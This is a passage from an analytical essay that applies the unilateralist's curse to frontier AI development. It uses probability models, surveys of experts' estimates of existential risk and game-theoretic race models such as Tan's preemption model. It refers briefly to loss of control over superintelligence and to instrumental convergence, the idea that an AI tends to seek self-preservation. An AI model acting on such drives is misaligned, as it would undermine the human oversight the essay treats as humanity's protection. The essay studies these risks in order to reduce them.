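But a party with a bad project would give the same reply. Since nobody knows *V*\*, we have to judge a decision rule by how well it works across all the possible cases. Suppose that an initiative is equally likely to be worth +1 or −1. If one party decides, the average gain is 0.34. If five parties can each act alone, it falls to 0.21, and with twenty it is less than 0.02. The extra parties launch some good initiatives that a single party would have missed, but they also launch many more bad ones.

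Deciding by majority would produce an average gain of 0.47, close to the maximum of 0.5. A majority of the five would approve a good initiative 97% of the time. Letting each party act alone would raise that by only three percentage points, but it would also raise the chance that a harmful initiative goes ahead from 3% to 58%.

The objection succeeds if good initiatives are common enough. With the same values of +1 and −1, five free deciders are better than one if the initiative has more than about a 73% chance of being good. But a developer can't establish that the chance is this high by pointing to its own low estimate of the danger, because that estimate may be wrong. It would need separate grounds for thinking that projects like this one usually turn out well.

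The calculation also overstates the case for acting, because it treats a good initiative that nobody undertakes as lost forever. Developers who hold back from building AI this year can usually build it later, but they can't reverse an extinction.

A lone optimist is in an even worse position. Suppose again that the initiative is as likely to be good as bad, and that exactly one of the five parties is in favour. Four of the five are very unlikely to misjudge a good initiative, but one of them will quite often misjudge a bad one, so the odds that the initiative is harmful are about 150 to 1. Real odds would be much less extreme, because the four may share an error or the optimist may know something that they don't. But a developer that finds itself alone should want to know which of these explanations is true before it acts. Bostrom and colleagues go further and propose a principle of conformity,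 under which every party in this position would become less ready to act alone.

### The record of people who acted alone

One can also defend unilateral action with historical examples. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, lists people who did great good without general approval, such as Harriet Tubman, who led enslaved people to freedom, and Ignaz Semmelweis, who urged doctors to wash their hands. The essay argues that conformity, loyalty and the punishment of dissenters already discourage people from acting alone, so a general rule against it would slow progress. Bostrom and colleagues accept that much important progress came from people whom existing institutions tried to stop, but they suspect that we remember the successes better than the failures.

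These examples are weaker support for risky technology than they seem. If Semmelweis had been wrong, some doctors would have washed their hands unnecessarily. Tubman took the greatest risks herself, to free people from slavery. Neither of them put all of humanity at risk of irreversible harm. Tolerating many lone experiments makes sense when most failures are small, but it works badly when a single failure could be irreversible.

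The 2013 version of the paper adds that a long run of good outcomes may be weaker evidence than it looks. If many people over the centuries bet on science and innovation, their results are connected, so their success might be closer to one lucky bet than to thousands of separate ones. This is possible, but it seems a little too convenient as an answer to several hundred years of progress. The difference in stakes is a better reason not to rely on the historical record.

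The essay makes an exception for fields such as weapons technology, on the grounds that people understand the dangers well and that well-meaning individuals acting alone are at most a minor factor. AI doesn't fit that description, because its developers disagree about the danger and some say they are building it for humanity's benefit.

### Where nothing else catches the mistake

Overoptimism does little damage when someone else will check the result. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the model but argues that institutions often keep the curse under control. In his example, a researcher's computer program identifies a promising malaria drug but also warns of possible side effects. Many others are searching too, so the researcher may just be the most optimistic of them. The researcher should still pass the drug on, because later stages of testing exist to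 detect such problems. Markets also depend on entrepreneurs who believe in ideas that most people think are worthless. Most of these ventures fail, and the losses fall mainly on their backers.

Armstrong thinks the curse deserves most attention in three situations: where there is a small chance of an extreme disaster, where regulation is weak, and where a technology is new. He named future AI as an example of all three. Extreme disasters are especially troublesome because there is so little data about them that people have to rely on theoretical models. Estimates from these models vary widely, so the most favourable one is likely to be far from the truth.

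The American state laws passed since he wrote provide little checking of this kind. Congress is considering a federal power to block unsafe models. That power would be more like the later stages of a drug trial, but an optimistic developer outside its reach could still go ahead.

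## How far risk estimates differ, and whether builders are the optimists

The five imaginary developers' estimates of the danger ranged from 1% to 25%. Real people's estimates differ far more. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists published estimates of the chance that AI destroys or permanently disempowers humanity, from under 0.01% (Yann LeCun, for years the chief AI scientist at Meta) to 99.9% (the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy). Such lists combine remarks made on different occasions about different outcomes. For Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, it gives 10–20%, while *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) gives 50%. Surveys that ask many people the same question are a better guide, but still not a very good one.

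### Surveys and forecasting tournaments

For the largest survey, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Grace, Stewart and colleagues received answers in October 2023 from 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues, about 15% of those they contacted. They asked 1,321 of these researchers how likely future AI advances were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5%, but a minority gave much higher figures, which raised the mean to 16%.

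Another 661 researchers estimated the chance of the same outcome arising because humans could not control advanced AI. Their median was 10%. Loss of control is only one of the ways AI could ruin humanity, so it can't be more likely than all of them together. Small changes of wording apparently changed the answers substantially. Grace and colleagues cite a more extreme case, in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on how researchers asked. The graduates gave much lower figures if they first saw the odds of other unlikely events. We can therefore infer very little from a gap between 5% and 10% in two surveys.

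The year before, the Forecasting Research Institute had tried to get more considered answers with its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Hadshar reports that 169 people made, discussed and revised forecasts between June and October 2022. About half were experts on AI or other global dangers, and the rest were superforecasters, people with an unusually accurate record on short-term questions. By the end, the median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. For a lesser catastrophe caused by AI, the medians were 12% for AI experts and 2.1% for superforecasters. The economist Ezra Karger defines such a catastrophe in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* as the death of at least a tenth of the world's population within five years.

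The tournament ended a month before the release of ChatGPT, and the 2023 survey is three years old. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) gives more recent figures from a standing panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public. In May and June 2026, the institute asked the panel about two possible futures. In the slow one, AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant. In the rapid one, it can match or surpass the best people at mental and physical tasks. The median expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 2% in the slow case and 10% in the rapid case.

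| Who answered | Outcome caused by AI | Median estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters in the 2022 tournament | extinction by 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI experts in the 2022 tournament | extinction by 2100 | 3% |
| AI researchers in 2023 (Grace and colleagues) | extinction or permanent disempowerment, no date | 5% |
| Superforecasters in the 2022 tournament | a tenth of humanity dead within five years, by 2100 | 2.1% |
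| AI experts in the 2022 tournament | the same | 12% |
| Experts in 2026, slow progress (Forecasting Research Institute) | the same | 2% |
| Experts in 2026, rapid progress (Forecasting Research Institute) | the same | 10% |

With the illustrative numbers used earlier, building AI lowers the total risk only if AI itself adds less than about 2.6%. In 2022, the median superforecaster's estimate of extinction risk from AI was below that threshold, and the median AI expert's was slightly above it. These estimates leave out existential catastrophes other than extinction. Evidently, careful people can hear one another's arguments and still disagree about whether to build.

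The 2026 panel also estimated the risks from causes other than AI, which the heads of the AI companies have not done. In the rapid case, the median chance of a catastrophe from any cause was 15%. Subtracting the 10% for AI leaves about 5 points for everything else. In the slow case, the median expert attributed roughly 30% of the total risk to AI. If the 2% for AI is 30% of the total, the total is about 7%, which again leaves about 5 points for everything else.

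Combining medians this way gives only a rough estimate, and most catastrophes of this size would not be existential. The panel also compared fast AI progress with slow progress, whereas the net-risk claim compares building AI with not building it. But the answers suggest that total risk roughly doubles when AI advances quickly and that the other dangers hardly shrink, which gives little support to the hope that advanced AI will remove much of the danger from war and disease.

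A lower bar for catastrophe produces much higher figures. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues questioned 272 experts over three rounds in late 2025 about 24 kinds of AI risk. They counted an outcome as catastrophic if, for example, it killed more than a million people or cost more than $100 billion. For AI with dangerous capabilities, such as designing weapons or deceiving people, the experts on average put the chance of such an outcome by 2030 at 21.5% if nobody took new precautions, and about 12% if governments and companies took practical ones. Forecasters in earlier tournaments had put the chance of 800 million deaths by 2030 at no more than 0.35%. These results are compatible because a $100 billion loss is far less severe than 800 million deaths. Developers who want to reassure people, or critics who want to alarm them, can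 therefore choose a definition that gives a suitable figure.

### What discussion changes

If people disagreed mainly because they had heard different arguments, talking would bring their views closer together. The tournament was a good test of this because, over four stages, it gave participants reasons to persuade one another as well as to be accurate. At the end, the AI experts' median estimate of extinction risk was still about eight times the superforecasters'. *Why They Disagree* describes a later project that brought small groups of opposing experts together for months, again with little convergence.

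Newcomers to the subject change their risk estimates more readily than experts do. In March 2026 Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke at Harvard about his book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and then discussed objections with Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compared the answers 89 listeners gave before and after the event. Their median estimate of the probability of extinction or permanent disempowerment, assuming that AI companies proceed largely unimpeded, rose from about 50% to about 70%. Of the fifteen people who had known only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten who called themselves experts, eight did not change their estimates and two lowered them.

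Listeners with different levels of knowledge gave similar estimates before the talk and different ones after it, so the talk created a disagreement. But people who attend such a talk are not typical, and ten experts are too few to prove much.

*Why They Disagree* finds that optimists and pessimists about AI disagree about causes and forecasts more than values. It uses several language models to break podcast guests' arguments into individual premises and find where opposed arguments first diverge. On existential risk, about 40% of these basic disagreements concerned cause and effect, 26% forecasts, 19% present facts and 11% values. LeCun and Yampolskiy, for example, both regard extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and whether humanity could recover from a serious failure. The method covers only what people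 say in public, and a speaker may have other motives. Still, the result fits the failure of the long discussions, since talking cannot show how a machine that nobody has built will behave.

This makes it harder for evidence to settle the matter before developers have to decide. Forecasts of the speed of progress can be checked as the years pass, but there is no safe way to test the claim that humanity could recover from losing control of a superintelligence.

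Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, found a similar division among 111 people with training or experience in AI. Some regarded future AI as a tool that its users could switch off, while others expected it to behave more like an agent with drives of its own. Those least worried also tended to know least about safety research. About 63% of the whole group had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or knew only the name. The term refers to the idea that an AI with almost any goal will tend to seek things like self-preservation. Ignorance may explain some of the optimism, but people who are already worried also have more reason to read about safety. Likewise, Grace and colleagues found that researchers who had thought a lot about the question gave a median of 9%, compared with 5% for those who had thought little about it, but nobody knows how much of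 that difference came from the thinking.

### Errors that developers share

If people who see AI as a tool are mistaken, they will tend to make the same mistakes. Frontier developers have further reasons to share errors, since they train their systems on much the same public text and test them on the same benchmarks. Anthropic's founders also came from OpenAI, and one of its major investors is Google, which owns DeepMind. Where people studied may matter too. In the 2023 survey, researchers who took their first degree in Asia gave a median risk of 10%, while those who took it in North America or Europe gave 5%.

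We can put shared error into the model of the unilateralist's curse. Suppose again that the initiative is harmful, with *V*\* = −1, and that any of five parties can undertake it. Let each party's error be

√0.5 × *S* + √0.5 × *e*

where *S* is a random amount common to all five and *e* is a random amount peculiar to that party. Both follow the standard bell curve. Each party's error then has the same typical size as before, but any two parties' errors have a correlation of 0.5. A party holds back if its error is no more than 1, which means that *e* is no more than √2 − *S*. For a given *S*, all five hold back with probability *F*(√2 − *S*)^5. Averaged over the possible values of *S*, this comes to about 59%, so the chance that somebody acts is 41%. With independent errors it was 58%.

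In this calculation, the shared part of the error is as likely to be pessimistic as optimistic. Suppose instead that all five parties overestimate the initiative's value by 0.5, perhaps because they rely on the same overly favorable safety tests, and that their errors are otherwise independent. Each then acts by mistake 31% of the time instead of 16%.

| Errors of the five parties | Chance that someone acts if *V*\* = −1 |
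|---|---|
| Independent | 58% |
| Correlation of 0.5 | 41% |
| Independent, plus a shared optimistic bias of 0.5 | 84% |
| Correlation of 0.5 and the same optimistic bias | 65% |

Shared error also makes a majority vote less reliable, because the parties' votes are no longer independent. With a correlation of 0.5 and no bias, a majority of the five would wrongly approve the initiative about 11% of the time instead of 3%.

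Surveys can't measure the error that experts share. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, found that differences between experts made up about half of the variation in their forecasts of AI progress, and each expert's own uncertainty made up the other half. Those differences reveal only the errors that experts don't share. If every expert underestimated the danger by the same amount, their answers would agree just as closely. Matching estimates should therefore reassure developers only slightly, particularly if the developers all learned about the subject from the same few hundred people.

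### Who stays in the field

People who think building advanced AI is too dangerous are less likely to found an AI company, join one or stay at one. The developers still able to build it are therefore not a random sample of those who have considered doing so.

If twenty groups consider starting an AI project whose true value is −1, and their errors are independent, on average about three will mistakenly judge it beneficial and go ahead. Those three will estimate its value at about +0.5 on average. If they consult one another, they will find that every developer agrees, because the seventeen groups that saw the danger aren't developers and nobody asks them. The chance that at least one group goes ahead is 97%, far higher than a developer would calculate by counting only its two rivals. The number of parties that matters for the unilateralist's curse includes everyone who could have built AI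 and chose not to.

There is some evidence that worried people leave. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* records that Hinton resigned from Google so that he could speak freely about the risks, and the Anthropic employee's resignation in September 2026 is another example. But a few well-known departures don't show that those who remain are unworried. Hinton's reason suggests that employees may say less than they believe. People who leave one developer may also join another. Jan Leike left OpenAI in 2024, complaining that safety had come second to new products, and joined Anthropic.

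Comparisons between people in industry and outsiders are less dramatic. Field asked respondents to rate, from 1 to 5, how far they agreed that people generally overstate catastrophic risks from AI. Those in industry averaged 3.57, academics 3.27 and AI safety researchers 1.57. With fewer than twenty people from industry, the gap between industry and academia could easily be chance. The safety researchers were an even smaller group, and they were selected for concern, since they had chosen their careers because the risk worried them. In the much larger survey by Grace and colleagues, researchers in industry and academia had the same median, 5%. We can't learn much about frontier developers from either result, because "industry" includes people who build shopping recommendations.

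The heads of AI companies do stand out in how fast they expect AI to advance. Murphy and colleagues found that the great majority of experts' forecasts were for much slower progress than these leaders implied when they warned that superintelligence was imminent. It would be unwise to dismiss the leaders' view as salesmanship. Kestin and Soares point out that AI became good enough to win the International Mathematical Olympiad more than a decade earlier than forecasters had predicted in 2021. But rapid progress is a reason for more concern, since the experts on the 2026 panel thought that it made an AI catastrophe about five times as likely.

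### Builders who expect disaster

Amodei and Musk, who head AI companies, have mentioned risks of 10–25%, well above the 5% median among AI researchers in 2023 and far above the superforecasters' figure. If selection simply favoured people with low estimates of the danger, the heads of AI companies would have some of the lowest.

Concern is common among their staff too. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier developers signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which warns of "a real risk" that AI will advance beyond people's ability to understand or control it. The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI, Meta AI and Google DeepMind. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop ways to slow AI development, saying that each company was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. One of them, Leo Gao of OpenAI, called the situation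 "a deadly race" that no individual participant was willing to leave.

The signatories chose to sign, so we can't infer from them what the average employee thinks. But they do show that a person can consider the work very dangerous and keep doing it. This is consistent with the model, in which a party acts on its estimate of the initiative's overall value, including but not limited to the danger. A builder may expect enormous benefits or, like Amodei, think that the danger would be greater without his company. According to Scher and colleagues, Musk has indicated that he joined the race because it would happen even without him.

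The people who remain may therefore have unusual beliefs about the benefits or about their rivals. This kind of selection is harder to notice, because listeners may reasonably conclude that an executive who publicly admits to a 20% chance of disaster isn't guilty of wishful thinking. But if the decision depends on a belief that others would build AI anyway, we should expect to find the error in that belief, since people who doubted it had less reason to join. Surveys that measure only estimates of the probability of extinction will not detect this error.

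### What the builders stand to gain

Bostrom and colleagues assume that all the parties care only about the common good. Real developers can also gain money, fame and power, which can affect the decision.

The first is that the prospect of gain distorts the estimate itself. People find it easier to believe their work is safe when they are paid to do it, and a developer's staff and investors all have a reason to underestimate the risk. This would be a shared optimistic bias like the one in the table. Kestin and Soares suggest that the choice of career could lower AI researchers' estimates of the danger, but that knowing the technical difficulties could raise them.

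Private gain can also lead a developer to build without biasing its estimate. Suppose each of the five developers counts its private reward as worth 0.5 on the model's scale. It will build whenever it estimates the value for humanity to be above −0.5. If the true value is −1, the chance that at least one of them builds is 84%, the same as if they had all overestimated the value by 0.5. If the reward also inflates their estimates by 0.5, the chance is 97%.

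Saeri and colleagues call this second problem moral hazard, in which those who control a risk don't bear most of the harm. Their experts thought that governments and developers of general-purpose AI had the greatest responsibility for preventing harm, while users and the public were the most vulnerable. A developer that slows down to make its systems safer bears the competitive disadvantage itself, but everyone benefits from the added safety.

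Extinction is a partial exception, because the developers would die too. A selfish executive who expected AI to kill everyone would have a strong reason to stop. But most people who build AI expect it to go well, and in that case they will receive a large share of the rewards. If it goes badly, they will die along with eight billion others, but a selfish developer would consider only their own death. Self-interest therefore restrains developers somewhat, though much less than the full harm would justify.

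People who warn of disaster can also have interests. Soares has a book to sell and runs an institute whose purpose depends on the danger being real, which is a good reason to read his survey with some care. But developers who disagree with an exaggerated warning can still go ahead.

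## When each developer believes its own AI would be safer

The model of the unilateralist's curse assumes that building AI has the same value whoever does it. Some developers reject that assumption. Amodei, for example, argues that Anthropic's existence lowers the risk from AI. A developer who thinks this way can decide to build AI it considers very dangerous, because it compares that AI with a rival's, which it expects to be more dangerous.

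Suppose a developer expects a rival to build an AI with a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe, and believes its own AI would have only a 10% chance. Building first then seems to cut the risk by ten percentage points. But the rival has the same estimates in reverse, so it hurries too. Both cut their testing short, and the risk from either AI rises to 25%. Each developer had originally estimated a 20% risk if it let the other build first, so by both developers' original estimates, the race has left everyone worse off than if either had given way.

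The two developers can't both be right about whose AI is safer. If they averaged their estimates, they would put each AI at a 15% risk, and neither would have a safety reason to go first. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, the finance researcher David Tan cites Amodei, Musk and Altman as leaders who have each justified speed by saying they are more careful than their rivals, and at most one of the three can be the most careful. But the race does harm even if one developer is right about the difference, because a 25% risk is worse than a 20% risk.

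The ten-point reduction in risk also depends on the developer winning and the rival then giving up. If the developer has an even chance of winning, the average risk is 15% even without haste, so entering the race lowers the risk by only five points. If the rival's AI arrives later and is no safer, humanity has to survive both. The chance of that is 0.9 × 0.8, or 72%, which leaves a total risk of 28%. A safer AI lowers the risk only if it replaces the more dangerous one or protects people from it.

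It is uncertain how much danger haste adds. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, point out that if a race doubles the speed of development, researchers have half as long to work with each generation of AI before a stronger one replaces it. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, simulates three companies moving from AI that can automate AI engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Racing takes them 18 months and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe, while following a common rule chosen to suit all three takes 69 months and lowers that chance to about 4%. Gan borrowed the 18 months and the 75% from another group's scenario, so the results are not estimates of the real danger, but they illustrate how much of it could come from speed.

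### The preemption model

Tan models two players, such as the United States and China, who can each deploy human-level AI. The first to deploy pays a cost *I* and, if the AI is safe, wins a prize *V*. In the simplest version the other player wins nothing. If the AI is unsafe, both suffer a loss *D*. Let *s* be the probability that it is safe. The first player's expected payoff is

*sV* − (1 − *s*)*D* − *I*

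and the other's is

−(1 − *s*)*D*

The expected loss from catastrophe is the same in both lines, so it cancels when a player compares going first with going second. Going first is therefore better whenever *V* is greater than *I*/*s*, no matter how bad the catastrophe would be.

Now suppose that a player trusts itself more than its rival. It puts the probability of safety at *s*₁ if it deploys and *s*₂ if the rival does. The advantage of going first becomes

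*s*₁*V* − *I* + (*s*₁ − *s*₂)*D*

Tan calls the last term the saviour premium, which is the harm that the player thinks it prevents by keeping the rival from deploying. The player goes first whenever *V* is above (*I* − (*s*₁ − *s*₂)*D*)/*s*₁. This threshold falls as *D* rises, so a self-confident player will go first for a smaller prize when a catastrophe would be worse.

Tan compares these players with a planner who decides for both. The planner counts the loss twice and deploys only if *V* is above (*I* + 2(1 − *s*)*D*)/*s*. The table applies the formulas to an AI with a 10% risk and a cost *I* of 1.

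| Loss to each player (*D*) | Prize needed to go first, if the rival's AI seems equally safe | The same, if the rival's risk seems to be 20% | Prize needed by a player with no rival | Prize needed by the planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 1.1 | 0.6 | 1.7 | 2.2 |
| 10 | 1.1 | 0 | 2.2 | 3.3 |
| 100 | 1.1 | none; it would pay to go first | 12.2 | 23.3 |

When *D* is 100, a prize of 5 is far too small to justify the risk for the planner or for a player without a rival, but two rivals would each deploy for it. Tan calls the range of prizes in which this happens the "suicide region", and it widens as *D* grows.

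His planner is still rather narrow because it counts only the two players' losses. If the players are companies, that leaves out almost everyone. Including the rest of humanity would multiply the loss much further, although a complete calculation would also include benefits to outsiders, such as cures, and any reduction in other dangers.

Tan also concludes that a limited AI disaster would not slow the race by itself, because it would only make players think *D* was larger, which could even speed up a player that trusts itself more than its rival. That seems too pessimistic, because a developer whose own system caused the disaster should lose some of its self-confidence, which would shrink the saviour premium.

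### What the result depends on

The formulas compare going first with going second, and include no payoff for the case in which neither player deploys. With a prize of 5 and a loss of 100 again, a player who thinks that both AIs carry a 10% risk expects −6.5 from going first and −10 from going second, so it deploys to limit its losses. But both players would much prefer that neither deploy, because they would then keep what they have, which we can count as zero.

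The self-confident player is in the same position. It expects −6.5 from going first and −20 from going second. Its confidence in itself makes going second look worse, but going first still looks no better than both players waiting. The saviour premium is therefore a reason to deploy only if the player already expects its rival to deploy.

Tan accepts that his model describes a race already under way, in which each player takes the other's progress as given. He contrasts it with *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, in which Abraham, Kavner and Moon let the players choose before the race starts, and mutual restraint can be stable when the danger outweighs the advantage of being first. Tan also thinks reliable monitoring could calm the race in his model as long as it showed that the rival was far from ready, though he expects a final sprint when the rival gets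 close.

The other essential assumption is that the winner takes nearly everything. If the loser receives a share *f* of the prize, the threshold for going first rises from *I*/*s* to *I*/((1 − 2*f*)*s*). A share of 40% makes the threshold five times as high, and an equal split removes the incentive to go first.

### When self-interest favours waiting

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) reaches a more hopeful result for two self-interested states. Each state can race, with a 15% chance of catastrophe if it wins, or pause, which in the model means taking every precaution. A safe victory is worth 1 and a safe defeat 0 if the winner takes everything. In a catastrophe, both states lose *C*.

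Suppose the two states are equally capable. If both pause, each has a 50% chance of winning, for an expected payoff of 0.5. A state that races while the other pauses raises its chance to 82% under the paper's main settings, so its expected payoff is 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15*C*). If *C* is above about 1.6, this is less than 0.5, so neither state gains by breaking a mutual pause.

If the rival is racing, a state must be much more fearful to prefer pausing. Joining the race is worth 0.425 − 0.15*C*, while pausing is worth about 0.18 − 0.12*C*, so pausing is better only if *C* is above about 8.9. Between this threshold and the lower one that applies when the rival pauses, each state prefers to do whatever the other does.

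These limits are easier to judge when expressed as risks. A government with a *C* of 1.6 would accept nearly a 40% chance of catastrophe to turn certain defeat into certain victory, and one with a *C* of 8.9 would accept about 10%. Many governments would presumably refuse both gambles if the catastrophe were human extinction, so even pausing alone would be rational for them.

However, the case for a lone pause depends on an odd feature of the model, which is that a state that pauses can still win. It has an 18% chance of finishing ahead of a racing rival with a perfectly safe AI, and this is how its restraint reduces the danger. A state that had really stopped would have no such chance. Its expected payoff would be −0.15*C*, compared with 0.425 − 0.15*C* if it raced. The expected loss from catastrophe would be the same either way, as in Tan's model, so no value of *C* would make stopping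 worthwhile.

The case for a mutual pause is stronger. If both states really stop, and each values the present situation at 0.5, a state that breaks the pause and is sure to win has an expected value of 0.85 − 0.15*C*. This is worse than keeping the pause if *C* is above about 2.3.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue more informally, starting from the payoffs that supporters of racing seem to assume. They lower two of them:

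| Outcome | Payoff assumed by supporters of racing | Revised payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 each | 3 each |
| One races alone | 4 | 3 |
| One holds back alone | 0 | 0 |
| Both race | 2 each | 1 each |

With the supporters' figures, racing is better whatever the rival does, which makes the situation a prisoner's dilemma. With the revised figures, a player whose rival holds back gains nothing by racing. The payoff for racing alone falls because the rival may be only a step behind, or may steal or sabotage the leading model, so a lead may not bring domination. The payoff when both race falls because a race raises several dangers, including nuclear war. The paper warns that only the order of the numbers matters, but even the order settles little here, because holding back only ties with racing when the rival holds back, and racing is still better when the rival races.

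Neither analysis deals directly with a party that trusts its own AI more than its rival's. Roussel and colleagues give both states the same risk and the same *C*, and leave differing beliefs to later work.

Companies that care only about profit can also restrain one another. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms that can change speed at any time while safety research advances at a steady rate. AI is dangerous only when it gets ahead of that research. If the danger is low, both firms race. If it is high, racing at full speed is no longer stable, and the firms can keep pace with safety research instead. In between, they may do either. The danger doesn't cancel out in this model because a leader that speeds up adds to a risk it would otherwise avoid, and because each firm can respond to what the other does. In Tan's model, by contrast, a player can only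 choose whether to be first.

### How decisive a lead is, and what each side knows

Much depends on how much a small lead is worth. *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) assumes that every competitor ends up with its own version of the technology and that the least restrained version sets the risk for everyone. Under these assumptions, a more careful competitor becomes weaker without making anyone safer, so it loosens its restrictions until they match the others'. The level of restriction they all settle on depends only on the competitor that most values winning.

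In Polborn's example, the prize is only a tenth as large as the loss from a catastrophe. If a competitor with 10% stronger technology beats a single rival 57% of the time, the two accept a 6.7% risk of catastrophe in the safest stable outcome. If the same advantage wins 95% of the time, they accept a risk of about 42%, even though they fear catastrophe just as much.

Extra competitors reduce the risk in this model, because a small edge is less likely to beat all of them. With five competitors, the two figures fall to about 4.5% and 32%. Gan finds the opposite, because each of his companies counts only its own share of the danger, which shrinks as more companies join. Polborn's result also assumes that the most reckless competitor's desire to win stays fixed. A newcomer might be more reckless than any existing competitor, and adding it could then raise the risk, much as an extra optimist does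 under the unilateralist's curse.

Believing that a lead would be decisive can make a race more dangerous. Katzke and Futerman (2024) similarly argue that if superintelligence would bring overwhelming military power, a race between states to build it makes both great-power war and loss of control more likely. They describe the situation as a trust dilemma, in which each side would hold back if it were confident that the other would too.

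Better information about a rival can make a race safer or more dangerous. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) find that states compete less when they learn they are far apart in the race, but drastically reduce safety when they learn they are close. They also find that, on balance, openness lowers the danger unless small leads are highly decisive. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, secrecy makes restraint harder to sustain because a firm can build a larger lead before its rival notices. A developer that hides its progress to protect a lead may therefore give its rival a reason to race.

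### Whether a rival would build anyway

A developer's case for going first depends on what the rival would do otherwise. Let *p* be the probability that the rival builds if the developer holds back. In the original example, holding back leaves a risk of 20% × *p*. Building first carries a 10% risk, assuming the developer is certain to win the race, so it is safer only if *p* is above 50%. If haste raises the developer's own risk to 15%, *p* has to be above 75%. If haste raises it to 25%, building first is riskier than holding back for any value of *p*.

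Even if a rival would build its AI anyway, it might do so later. If the rival would take three more years, and safety research in that time would bring the risk from its AI below 10%, the developer would do better to let the rival build it.

A company joining a field that already has several strong competitors is probably right that others would soon get as far without it, since they will carry on whether or not it joins. But a latecomer is also less likely to finish first or to replace anyone else's AI. The leader has the best chance of doing so, but it has less reason to think that others would soon get as far without it.

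People have been badly wrong about such races. *Are you really in a race?* describes two American crash programmes that began from a mistaken belief about a rival. One was the Manhattan Project, although Germany had decided against a comparable effort. The other was the missile programme of 1957 to 1962, which was meant to close a gap that did not exist. Einstein said in 1947 that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known the Germans would fail. The mistake was also slow to correct, and few of the project's scientists followed Rotblat in leaving when it became clear that Germany had no bomb.

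The German case suggests that a shared danger can restrain a rival. Polborn recounts that physicists on both sides feared a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. According to the memoirs of Albert Speer, Germany's armaments minister, this possibility contributed to Hitler's decision not to pursue a bomb. We should treat a minister's memoirs cautiously, but if Speer was right, the Americans were racing an opponent already deterred in part by a fear they shared.

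A developer can also make the premise true by acting on it. Suppose the rival has a 40% chance of building if the developer holds back, but a 90% chance if the developer enters. Holding back leaves a risk of 8%, which is better than the developer's own 10%. If the developer enters anyway, it will probably see the rival racing and conclude that it was right to worry. But the rival's racing is partly a response to the developer's entry, so it is poor evidence of what the rival would have done otherwise.

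An experiment offers some support for this. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, paired 338 people in a game in which unsafe choices brought faster progress and more money, but also a growing chance of a setback. Raising the maximum chance of a setback from 60% to 90% made no clear difference to how often people chose the unsafe option. But the odds of an unsafe choice were nearly twice as high just after the opponent had made one, and players who had fallen behind also took more risks. The researchers looked for these patterns after their original hypotheses had failed. A setback also hurt only the player who suffered it, so the game tests how people respond to a rival but not how they treat a danger to everyone.

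Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum decline to say whether a country should race against an opponent who was certain to race, because they consider such certainty unrealistic. In July 2025 they saw no true race between states to human-level AI, since government spending was modest and researchers and models moved freely. Companies are already racing one another, but governments can change what companies do, so the claim that a competing company will build the AI anyway is partly a prediction about regulation.

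Politicians who believe that AI development is unavoidable may help to make it so. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), a study of US Senate hearings in 2023 and 2024, finds that industry witnesses often presented it that way. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who thought superhuman AI might be only a couple of years away, was one of the few people who could have tried to bring about a pause, but he said, "I don't think it's going to happen."

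## How a careful party should discount its own judgement

A well-meaning party that knows about the unilateralist's curse can try to correct for it. Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity, under which anyone who can undertake or block an initiative alone should become less willing to do so, by just enough that the group would have no overall bias if every member did the same. They suggest that the parties can share their information and reasons, each can lower its own estimate, or each can keep its estimate but let somebody else decide.

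### Sharing information and reasons

If five developers disagree because they have seen different evidence, they can show it to one another. In the model, sharing evidence works very well because their independent errors largely cancel out. Agreement also seems to follow from Robert Aumann's 1976 proof that rational people can't disagree about a probability if they started from the same beliefs and their current estimates are common knowledge among them.

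Real developers didn't start from the same beliefs, and months of discussion between optimists and pessimists have changed few minds. Sometimes the dispute is also about whether to share information at all. Bostrom and colleagues imagine scientists who accidentally create an airborne form of HIV. The scientists can't ask the world's virologists whether to publish the discovery without revealing it. Similarly, a developer may have to describe a new training method to its rivals to ask them whether it is too dangerous.

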